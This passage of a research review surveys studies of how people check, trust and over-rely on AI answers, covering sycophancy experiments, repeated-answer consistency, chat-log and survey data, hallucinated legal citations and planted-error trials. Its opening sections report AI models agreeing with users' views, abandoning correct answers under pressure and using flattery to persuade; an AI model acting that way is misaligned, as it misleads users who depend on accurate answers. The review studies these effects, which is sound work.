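*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, goes along with users' views. With no special instructions, the model matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time on sets of two-option questions, where a neutral model would average 50 percent. The researchers then tested it on factual questions while a simulated user argued repeatedly for a different answer. The model with no special instructions ended up correct on 60 percent of the questions, compared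 with 82 percent for a version instructed to put accuracy first and 9 percent for one instructed to agree. All the versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without such pressure.

When 200 people discussed policy questions with the different versions, they gave the accuracy-first model, which had best resisted pressure, an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, against 4.26 for the ordinary one. This suggests that users can place more trust in a less dependable model. It doesn't show that they knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and the accuracy-first model may have seemed less pleasant.

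People seeking personal advice also trust a model more when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who got the agreeable model felt about 25 percent more strongly that they were in the right, and trusted the model more. Participants often called agreeable models "objective" or "fair".

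In another of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came from either a person or an AI. The participants trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced their judgement just as much.

People may also fail to notice that a model is agreeing too readily. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 novices fix machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference.

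Users do notice flattery, however. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They noticed more sycophancy as the flattery increased, especially once it went beyond ordinary support, and their trust didn't rise steadily with it. One plausible reading is that obvious flattery works as a warning sign, while milder flattery passes for good service. An applicant who asks "The deadline is 15 January, isn't it?" should give a yes less weight than the same date in reply to "When is the deadline?" If the assistant changes its answer after the applicant objects, that isn't good evidence that the first answer was wrong.

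### What readers can still catch

The arguments against relying on style mostly don't apply to content. To show what content can reveal, Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. The correct answer is that some energy turns into heat and sound when the ball deforms against the floor. If the AI answers that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved can reject this immediately. A third answer cites the work-energy theorem and attributes the lower bounces to the work gravity does as the ball rises. This sounds expert, but the ball regains that energy on the way down. The student can work this out if the terminology doesn't discourage them from trying.

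The student doesn't need to know the answer beforehand, only some physics that the answer has to fit. That knowledge lets the student spot errors even in fluent prose. This check may still fail, since a student who wrongly believes that energy gets used up will accept the second answer and may doubt the correct one.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) found that readers can respond to differences in content when the style stays much the same. They used GPT-4 to write three dialogues of equal length about exercise and mental health, and gave each of 99 Polish university students one to read. The first was accurate, the second made doubtful claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and the third described invented processes, such as "cellular memory purification". On a seven-point scale,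 the students rated their credibility at an average of 5.30, 3.73 and 3.36. Students who thought the dialogue was between two people rated it about as credible as those who thought it involved an AI.

The students clearly told good information from bad, though they didn't rate the invented processes significantly lower than the milder pseudoscience. Even the worst dialogue scored close to the middle of the scale. Readers also had its strange vocabulary as a warning sign, which they wouldn't have with a wrong date or dosage.

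The researchers mainly studied intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's own beliefs may be wrong. More humble students gave lower credibility ratings to the two pseudoscientific dialogues (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility had almost no relation to ratings of the accurate one (−0.04). If humility simply made people suspicious, it should have lowered all three ratings. However, only 33 students read each dialogue, and a direct comparison between the accurate and the most pseudoscientific dialogue was not statistically significant, although pooling the two pseudoscientific groups did produce a significant difference. Rządeczka and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it can't show whether humility itself caused the better judgements. They also propose that humility evolved to protect people from exploitation, but the experiment didn't test this.

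Content is less help with dates, names, quotations and statistics, because many false ones fit everything the reader knows.

### Type of claim and internal contradiction

A user who can't judge a particular claim may still know that claims of its type are often wrong. References are the clearest example. Kubsch cites a 2026 study by Ghareeb and colleagues, which found that a leading model fabricated 44.5 percent of the references in research proposals it drafted without consulting the literature. Someone who knows this has good reason to look up such a reference even if it looks perfect. Kubsch also cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues in which physicians judged 5 to 13 percent of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe.

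These figures measure different failures, so they don't show that references are several times riskier than medical answers. The reference figure also applies only to a model working without sources. Still, the type of claim has an advantage over fluency and tone as a warning sign, because users can recognise a reference or a date however well the text is written. They can't tell from the type of claim which references are false, but they can make a habit of checking them.

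Internal contradiction is a more specific sign. If an answer gives the deadline as 15 January in one sentence and 8 January in another, at least one date is wrong, and the applicant can see this without outside knowledge. But readers often miss contradictions. Friedman and colleagues planted them in answers by changing the final conclusion and leaving the correct reasoning in place. Participants accepted between 46 and 75 percent of these answers, depending on length, even though their only task was to find mistakes.

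Because the researchers created these contradictions, the experiment can't show how often a model's real errors involve a contradiction. A contradiction is a good reason to check an answer, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the answer is right, since an assistant that has retrieved last year's page may give a consistent account of last year's rules.

### Asking the same question again

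A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. If it gives 15 January once and 8 January the next time, the applicant knows that at least one answer is wrong. If the answers match, the applicant learns much less.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question in a run. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct, but the relationship was weak to moderate, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (1 would be a perfect relationship). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of the science cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard, so that error rate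 doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Newer models reason at length before answering, which makes them more accurate but can also make them more likely to repeat the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38 to 51 percent. Someone who asked that model each problem twice with reasoning on, and looked for disagreement, would therefore miss about half the cases in which both answers were wrong.

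Reasoning also reduced the number of problems the model usually got wrong, by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A user of the reasoning model would therefore see fewer errors, but repeating a question would expose a smaller share of them. Althoubi reports that Tan and colleagues found a similar limit in 2025. Disagreement between repeated answers detected errors that varied well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but it scored 0.46 for errors that the model repeated every time.

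Consistency may be more useful for choosing a model than for judging its answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that how consistently different models apply medical concepts is related to how prone they are to known mistakes. But within a single model, consistency on a particular concept didn't predict where it would make mistakes.

Asking a different company's assistant should help if the two make different mistakes, but sometimes they make the same ones. In a smaller comparison, Ding found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Two assistants can also retrieve the same outdated page. Comparing assistants is also an explicit check, because the applicant has to deliberately ask again to find out whether the answers disagree. An applicant who has time to do that usually has time to check the deadline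 on the scholarship page.

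## What people check in everyday use

Most people who use AI assistants say they check at least some of the answers, but they may misremember or want to seem careful. Researchers can also examine records of what people typed and clicked. These records don't depend on memory, but chat logs miss checks made elsewhere, such as when an applicant reads a deadline in a chat and then looks it up on the scholarship page.

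### What people say they check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people in the winter of 2024–25, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who used AI chatbots, 38 percent said they always verified the answers, 51 percent said they did so selectively, and 11 percent said they never did.

Selective checkers described two main reasons for checking. Some checked when a mistake would have consequences, for example in a university essay. Others checked when an answer felt wrong, and one participant wrote of following a "gut instinct" about strange answers. Someone who checks for the first reason would verify the scholarship deadline even if the date seemed plausible. Checking for the second reason relies on background monitoring. One participant did both, and was also more likely to check when they couldn't judge the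 answer from their own knowledge. This extra check is sensible because people have the least knowledge to help them notice errors in those answers.

Some of the participants who said they always check AI output also admitted relying on AI summaries without checking them. Perhaps they didn't think of a summary as information that needed checking, although it can misreport the original text. The survey also showed participants an example of a hallucination, and a few said it had shaken their trust. Seeing the example may have made some of their other answers more cautious.

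Other surveys suggest that people check less. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. Differences in question wording could explain much of the gap. Someone who checks half of the AI answers they use could truthfully report both verifying selectively and relying on unchecked output.

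*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports that 67.3 percent of 153 frequent chatbot users agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", and only 10.5 percent disagreed. Asked which outputs they always verified, 68 percent chose factual content, 52 percent numbers, 48 percent work-related output and 37 percent creative ideas. These users apparently sort claims by type, as a habitual checker would. But about half of the sample, which was mostly computing and engineering people, didn't claim to check numbers every time.

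### Whether people who trust more check less

If trust excludes checking, as some philosophers argue, people who trust chatbots more should check them less. Pyae tested this by comparing answers to the double-checking question with answers to "I generally trust the chatbot's answers". The correlation was 0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean that checking falls in a straight line as trust rises. Even a correlation of −0.15 would mean that differences in trust account for only about 2 percent of the variation in checking.

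However, the result is less conclusive than the interval makes it look. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and a single question is a noisy measure. Noise pulls a correlation toward zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust question × reliability of checking question)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If it were 0.6 for both questions, an observed correlation of −0.15 would correspond to a true one of −0.25. Five people gave the same response to all ten rating questions, which suggests that they weren't reading them. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae therefore reports no detectable association and doesn't claim to have proved that trust and checking are independent.

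The participants were also unusual. Pyae recruited them from technology-oriented online communities. Seventy percent were students, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. They had probably heard many times that they should check a chatbot's answers, which may have affected both what they did and what they said they did.

The survey shows that people can describe themselves as both trusting and checking. Of the 153 participants, about 103 said they double-checked and 56 said they generally trusted the answers, so at least 6 must have said both. If the two answers were unrelated, around 38 would have said both. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, then added, "However, i always check the response."

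Levy and Keren could reply that these people only rely on chatbots and call it trust, since people who agree that they generally trust the answers may mean only that they think the answers are usually right. The survey can't settle this philosophical question because it didn't cover whether people put the possibility of error out of mind. But it is evidence against the practical assumption that people who feel more trust will necessarily stop checking.

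Comparing different people also can't show whether one person checks less when they are more confident in the AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing this by collecting 936 examples of specific work tasks from 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mostly involve handling information. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

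The two surveys are compatible. Someone's overall trust in chatbots might be a poor predictor of how much they check, while confidence that the AI can handle a particular task makes them less likely to check its work there. We would expect this pattern if people trust an assistant on grammar but check its dates. However, Lee and colleagues asked about critical thinking, which is broader than checking, and they too relied on self-reports. People may also be most confident in AI on easy tasks that need little thought anyway.

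### What conversation records show

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what users typed immediately after receiving an answer. They took 489,283 pairs, each consisting of an answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people had shared publicly, and the researchers used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to their collection. An AI model gave each reply one of four labels:

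| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without visible doubt | "Now help me with the essay." |
| Checking | Asks for evidence or confirmation, without offering another answer | "Where does it say that?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or proposes a different one | "The notice says Monday." |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't engage with a checkable claim | "Hello again." |

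About three-quarters of the replies qualified, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 percent of those. The rate was 30.3 percent in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat. People may be more likely to share a conversation publicly if something odd happened in it, which could explain part of the difference.

The figure of 28.7 percent doesn't measure how often people verify answers, and the true rate could be higher or lower. A user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking but is only asking the same source again, and a user who challenges an answer may be relying on a mistaken memory. Checks made outside the conversation don't show up unless the user mentions them. Suppose the assistant gives the deadline as 15 January and the applicant opens the scholarship page. If the page agrees, the applicant will probably move on to the essay, and the reply will count as accepting.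 If the page says 8 January and the applicant tells the assistant, the reply will count as challenging. If the applicant corrects the calendar and closes the chat, there is no reply, so Biswas and Lin leave the answer out of their sample.

The model's labels are fairly accurate when they mark a reply as checking or challenging. A human reviewer examined 200 replies with each label and agreed with 89 percent of the checking labels and 92 percent of the challenging labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

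Biswas and Lin also looked at whether answers gave users sources they could open. They flagged 31.9 percent of the answers as appealing to an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. A manual review suggested that about a third of the flagged appeals were false positives, which would lower the share to about 21 percent, still 16 times the share with a web address. An applicant who reads that a date comes from "the official notice" may feel that someone has already checked it, even though the answer doesn't link to the notice.

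This comparison probably understates how often users saw a source. The collections preserve text better than the links and source panels shown on screen. In Perplexity's records, for example, about 40 percent of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source, though users may have seen one. The conversations also end in 2025.

The wording of an answer was only weakly related to whether users questioned it. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10 percent higher than after other answers, once the researchers had adjusted for differences such as topic and length. The subject of the conversation, what the user wanted and how far the conversation had gone predicted the user's next reply slightly better than the features of the answer did, though neither set of factors predicted it well. This suggests that users were not responding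 mainly to warning signs in the text.

### Why some conversations contain most of the checking

Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the tenth with the highest share of checks or challenges had them in more than 70 percent of those replies. Such conversations were more common when people began by asking for technical help (14 percent) or information (12 percent) than when they began with a writing task (5 percent).

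Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. This could mean that catching one mistake makes a user more alert, or that users question answers throughout some conversations and hardly at all in others. To separate the two explanations, Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. The difference almost disappeared. It was slightly negative across all conversations and positive, by about 4 points, in those with ten or more qualifying replies.

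Questioning one answer seems to make users only a little more likely to question the next. This gives little support to Levy's worry that a small increase in suspicion tends to escalate, at least within a single conversation with an AI. The records don't show whether the sceptical conversations happened because the users were habitually careful, the tasks were difficult or the assistant kept making mistakes. Users with technical questions also get feedback when they try a suggested fix and see whether the program still crashes.

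### Finished-looking work and unopened links

People may question an answer less when it looks like finished work. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI classifiers to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12 percent produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool.

Users put more effort into directing these conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in other conversations, and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

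These differences are small, and the polish of the output may not have caused them. Anthropic points out that facts may matter less in designing an app than in a legal analysis, and that people can evaluate a program by running it, which the chat doesn't record. The second explanation is weaker for documents, because someone who downloads a tidy timetable of scholarship deadlines might not notice a mistake until a deadline had passed.

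Browsing records, unlike chat logs, can show whether people open a source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. Google placed AI summaries above the results in 12,593 of 68,879 searches, or about 18 percent, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Pew's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, found that people clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

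The 1 percent figure is the closest these studies come to directly counting people who open the source behind an AI answer. Some people who clicked on an ordinary result may also have been checking the summary. But even if all of them were, at least 91 percent of visits included no click from that page to check it.

People were not necessarily careless in the 91 percent of searches where they followed no link. Many searches are about matters too trivial to check, and someone who wants to confirm a deadline may type in the university's address instead. People also click on links to learn more or buy something, so the drop from 15 to 8 percent is partly a drop in reading and shopping. Google may also show summaries mainly for questions that a short answer settles, and people would have clicked less often on those pages even without a summary.

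### Comparing what people say with what they do

Surveys count people, while the records count answers or visits, so the two can differ widely even if people don't greatly exaggerate how much they check. Two-thirds of Pyae's participants said they double-checked, while users questioned 29 percent of answers in the chat logs and followed a summary's links in 1 percent of visits. Suppose 67 of 100 users look up one answer in four and the other 33 look up none. All 67 might say that they double-check, yet only about 17 percent of answers get checked. Pyae's question also covered only information that people act on, and much of what people ask an AI leads to no action.

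People may still overstate their checking. They know that they are supposed to double-check, and the participants who always verified except when they used summaries show how easily people forget their exceptions. To measure the gap properly, a study would have to ask people how much they check and then record what the same people do both inside and outside the chat. None of these studies did that. They support the conclusion that many people check some answers and that most answers get no visible check. They don't show whether people check the answers that are wrong, which matters most to the applicant.

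### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers have a clear duty to make sure that the court decisions they cite exist, and their mistakes can become public. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Some courts have since spelled out the duty. A rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

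Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated content. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) explains that the database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such content. It doesn't cover every fake citation and can't include those that no court noticed.

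The total doesn't measure how often lawyers fail to check. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a decision or that they should. Also, no one knows how many filings involved AI and contained no invented material, and that number may be very large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Charlotin thinks that, all things considered, there are not that many hallucination cases.

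Individual cases are more revealing because they show that people can know about the problem and still not check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence of the filing. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, this was an unopened source of the kind Pew counted, though opening it was part of the prosecutor's job.

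*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who responded only partly to a warning that a brief he had filed contained fabricated quotations from real cases. He deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the brief said about the cases. He almost certainly knew the risk, since he led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained over 200 people. The judge made him pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm. A search of a legal database would have confirmed that the cases existed, so the error could be found only by reading them.

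Courts appear to be catching fewer AI errors. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had found only 117 in the fourth by late November. That is a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although some decisions may reach the database late. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which seems plausible. But *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If these are harder to notice than an invented case, the number of errors that courts catch could fall faster than the number that lawyers file.

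In court, the opposing lawyer gains by exposing a false citation, and the judge may try to read the case. Most AI answers are never read by someone with that kind of incentive to find errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers neglected to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

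## Experiments on over-reliance

Experimenters measure how often people accept wrong AI answers by planting the errors themselves. Chat logs and court decisions can't be used to measure this, because nobody knows how many of the answers were wrong. The experimenters ask questions with known answers, arrange for the AI to get some of them wrong, and record each participant's final answer. To study the deadline case, they could give a hundred applicants a wrong date and count how many wrote it in their calendars.

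### Counting both kinds of mistake

Such an experiment produces two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs followed ÷ wrong outputs seen

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs seen

Researchers need both, because people can agree with an AI often, including when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Each of the three users in this table follows it 80 times.

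| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Carla | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 25% | 100% |

Anna accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Ben follows right and wrong answers equally often, so he does no better than if he rejected answers at random. Carla rejects only right answers. All three agree with the AI 80 percent of the time, so their agreement rate doesn't measure how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

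Real participants tend to behave more like Ben than Anna. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Overall, participants followed about 61 percent of the wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice (under-reliance). Those who saw the advice in a richer format followed more of the correct advice (77 percent, compared with 68) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35 percent, compared with 44). The richer format made participants more compliant but did not detectably improve their judgement.

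Many experiments also include a group that works without the AI. Someone who follows a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, and the unaided group shows how often that happens. If most people in this group get a question right, people with the AI could probably have rejected a wrong answer to it.

### Complacency and bias before chatbots

Researchers first studied these mistakes among people who supervise automatic systems, such as pilots and industrial plant operators. Automation complacency means monitoring such a system too little, as when a pilot stops comparing the autopilot's behaviour with the instruments. Automation bias means relying on a decision aid's output instead of looking for other information. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report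 it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency. Automation bias influenced teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions didn't prevent it.

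Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both problems depend on attention. This would help explain how a lawyer can know that AI invents cases and still file one. It also fits the scholarship applicant, who asks about the deadline while trying to write an essay. The applicant could commit an error of commission by copying a wrong date, or an error of omission by never learning about a required form that the assistant didn't mention. The recent experiments with chatbots mostly measure errors of commission, so they may miss errors of omission.

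### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, the deliberate handing of a task to a tool such as a calculator.

In their first study, 359 people in a laboratory answered seven reasoning questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. A question of this type might say that a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and that the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people would say that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. In the study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

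Participants consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

The effect on accuracy was smaller than one might expect from the 80 percent figure. People working alone answered 46 percent of the questions correctly. Those with the assistant answered 71 percent correctly when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. A faulty assistant lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The drop couldn't have been much larger, because people often didn't use the assistant and more than half of the unaided answers were already wrong.

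Access to the assistant also made people more confident, with an average rating of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among participants who had received more wrong answers. Advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate.

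A second study gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the assistant, time pressure reduced accuracy from 47 to 33 percent. When people under time pressure consulted the assistant, they followed 72 percent of its wrong answers and 67 percent of its right ones, so they showed no sign of telling them apart. People without a time limit did only slightly better, following 75 percent of the wrong answers and 80 percent of the right ones.

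Across their three studies, Shaw and Nave classify as surrender 73 percent of the cases in which people consulted a faulty assistant. That label goes beyond what they observed, because they recorded whether participants gave the assistant's wrong answer, not how carefully participants had considered it. Someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing also counts as having surrendered. The figure is therefore a good measure of over-reliance, but a less sure guide to how little people were thinking.

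### Physicians given flawed advice

Physicians have more relevant knowledge than most people who ask an AI a question, and some are also trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically.

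Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the model.

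Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group also ranked the correct diagnosis highest in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse for them than no advice. It also had no group without the course, which may have helped somewhat but clearly didn't stop the errors from lowering the physicians' scores.

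The same team tested a newer model in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. All of the physicians received the flawed recommendations, but those who also saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher. This suggests that physicians without the ratings missed errors they could have caught.

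### Searching with a language model

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used an error that a model made on its own instead of inventing one. They asked 90 people in the United States to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some participants had an ordinary search engine, and 51 had a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

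For the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the group with the language model took about half as long. For the fifth pair, which included the Toyota 4Runner, the task called for cargo space with the rear seats down. The model often gave the 4Runner's figure with the seats up, so a large car appeared to have very little room. On this pair, 93 percent of participants with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those with the language model.

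Of the people using the model, 27 received a wrong answer and all 27 chose the wrong car, an over-reliance rate of 100 percent. The other 24 received the right answer and chose the right car. No one who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although a large SUV with hardly any cargo space might have seemed odd. Afterwards, these participants rated their tool about as reliable as the search engine group rated theirs.

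Some participants avoided the error, apparently without suspecting one. Most people who got the wrong answer from a single query had pasted the whole question into the tool, while those who got the right answer tended to put it in their own words. All eleven people who used four or more queries got correct figures. Breaking the question into parts seems to have protected them much as a habitual check would.

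Spatharioti and colleagues ran the experiment in the spring of 2023, and a current assistant would be much less likely to confuse the two measurements. The model's age matters less for how people responded to the wrong figure. A similar group in the researchers' second experiment rarely asked a follow-up question. Of 19 people who asked the model for the full comparison, two followed up when it was right and two when it was wrong, so following up did not seem to depend on whether the answer was correct.

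### What feedback and money change

People judge advice better when they are paid for correct answers and told which answers were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third study, 450 people answered the same kind of questions online. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice it consulted, compared with 20 percent in a group without payment or feedback. It also followed slightly more of the right advice (92 percent, compared with 88 percent).

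They became better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it, with d′ rising from about 0.3 to 1.2. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

The group with payment and feedback evidently thought harder about the questions, since they answered 64 percent correctly without the assistant, compared with 42 percent for the other group. Thinking harder gave them answers of their own to compare with the assistant's, which may explain most of the improvement. Learning about the assistant may have contributed little, because it was right or wrong at random and a wrong answer on one question didn't help participants predict the next.

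Feedback can also teach people about the source, if the source is consistent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model argued for answers the researchers had assigned. These answers were always right for some participants, always wrong for others, and right half of the time for others.

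When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, a model could be wrong in every conversation and lose no influence, since the consistently wrong model persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the consistently right one 38 percent.

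Like Temp2 in Clark's thermometer story, participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned within four conversations to discount a bad model, as long as they saw evidence of its failures. Without that evidence, they learned nothing useful about the model from talking to it. Their reliance was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, which is how default trust should work if such evidence is available.

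In another of these experiments, people followed language models more often than human advisers (83 percent, compared with 65). This partly supports Maynard's suggestion that AI text makes people less wary. But the models' arguments may just have been better, and the researchers found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

### Rejecting good advice

People don't always rely too much on AI. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians seem to have used it too little. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, some with a language model and some with only conventional resources. Their median scores were 76 and 74 percent respectively, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model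 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

Physicians with the model gained about two points, though they could apparently have gained 16. Some may have seen a correct diagnosis and kept their own. Others may have asked the model narrower questions than the researchers did when they tested it alone, so they never received the better answer to reject. Only the first case is under-reliance in the strict sense, and researchers can't distinguish the two using only final scores.

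The same physician could easily make both the mistake seen in Qazi's study and the opposite one seen in Goh's, because someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad will follow some bad ones and reject some good ones.

### Experts and novices

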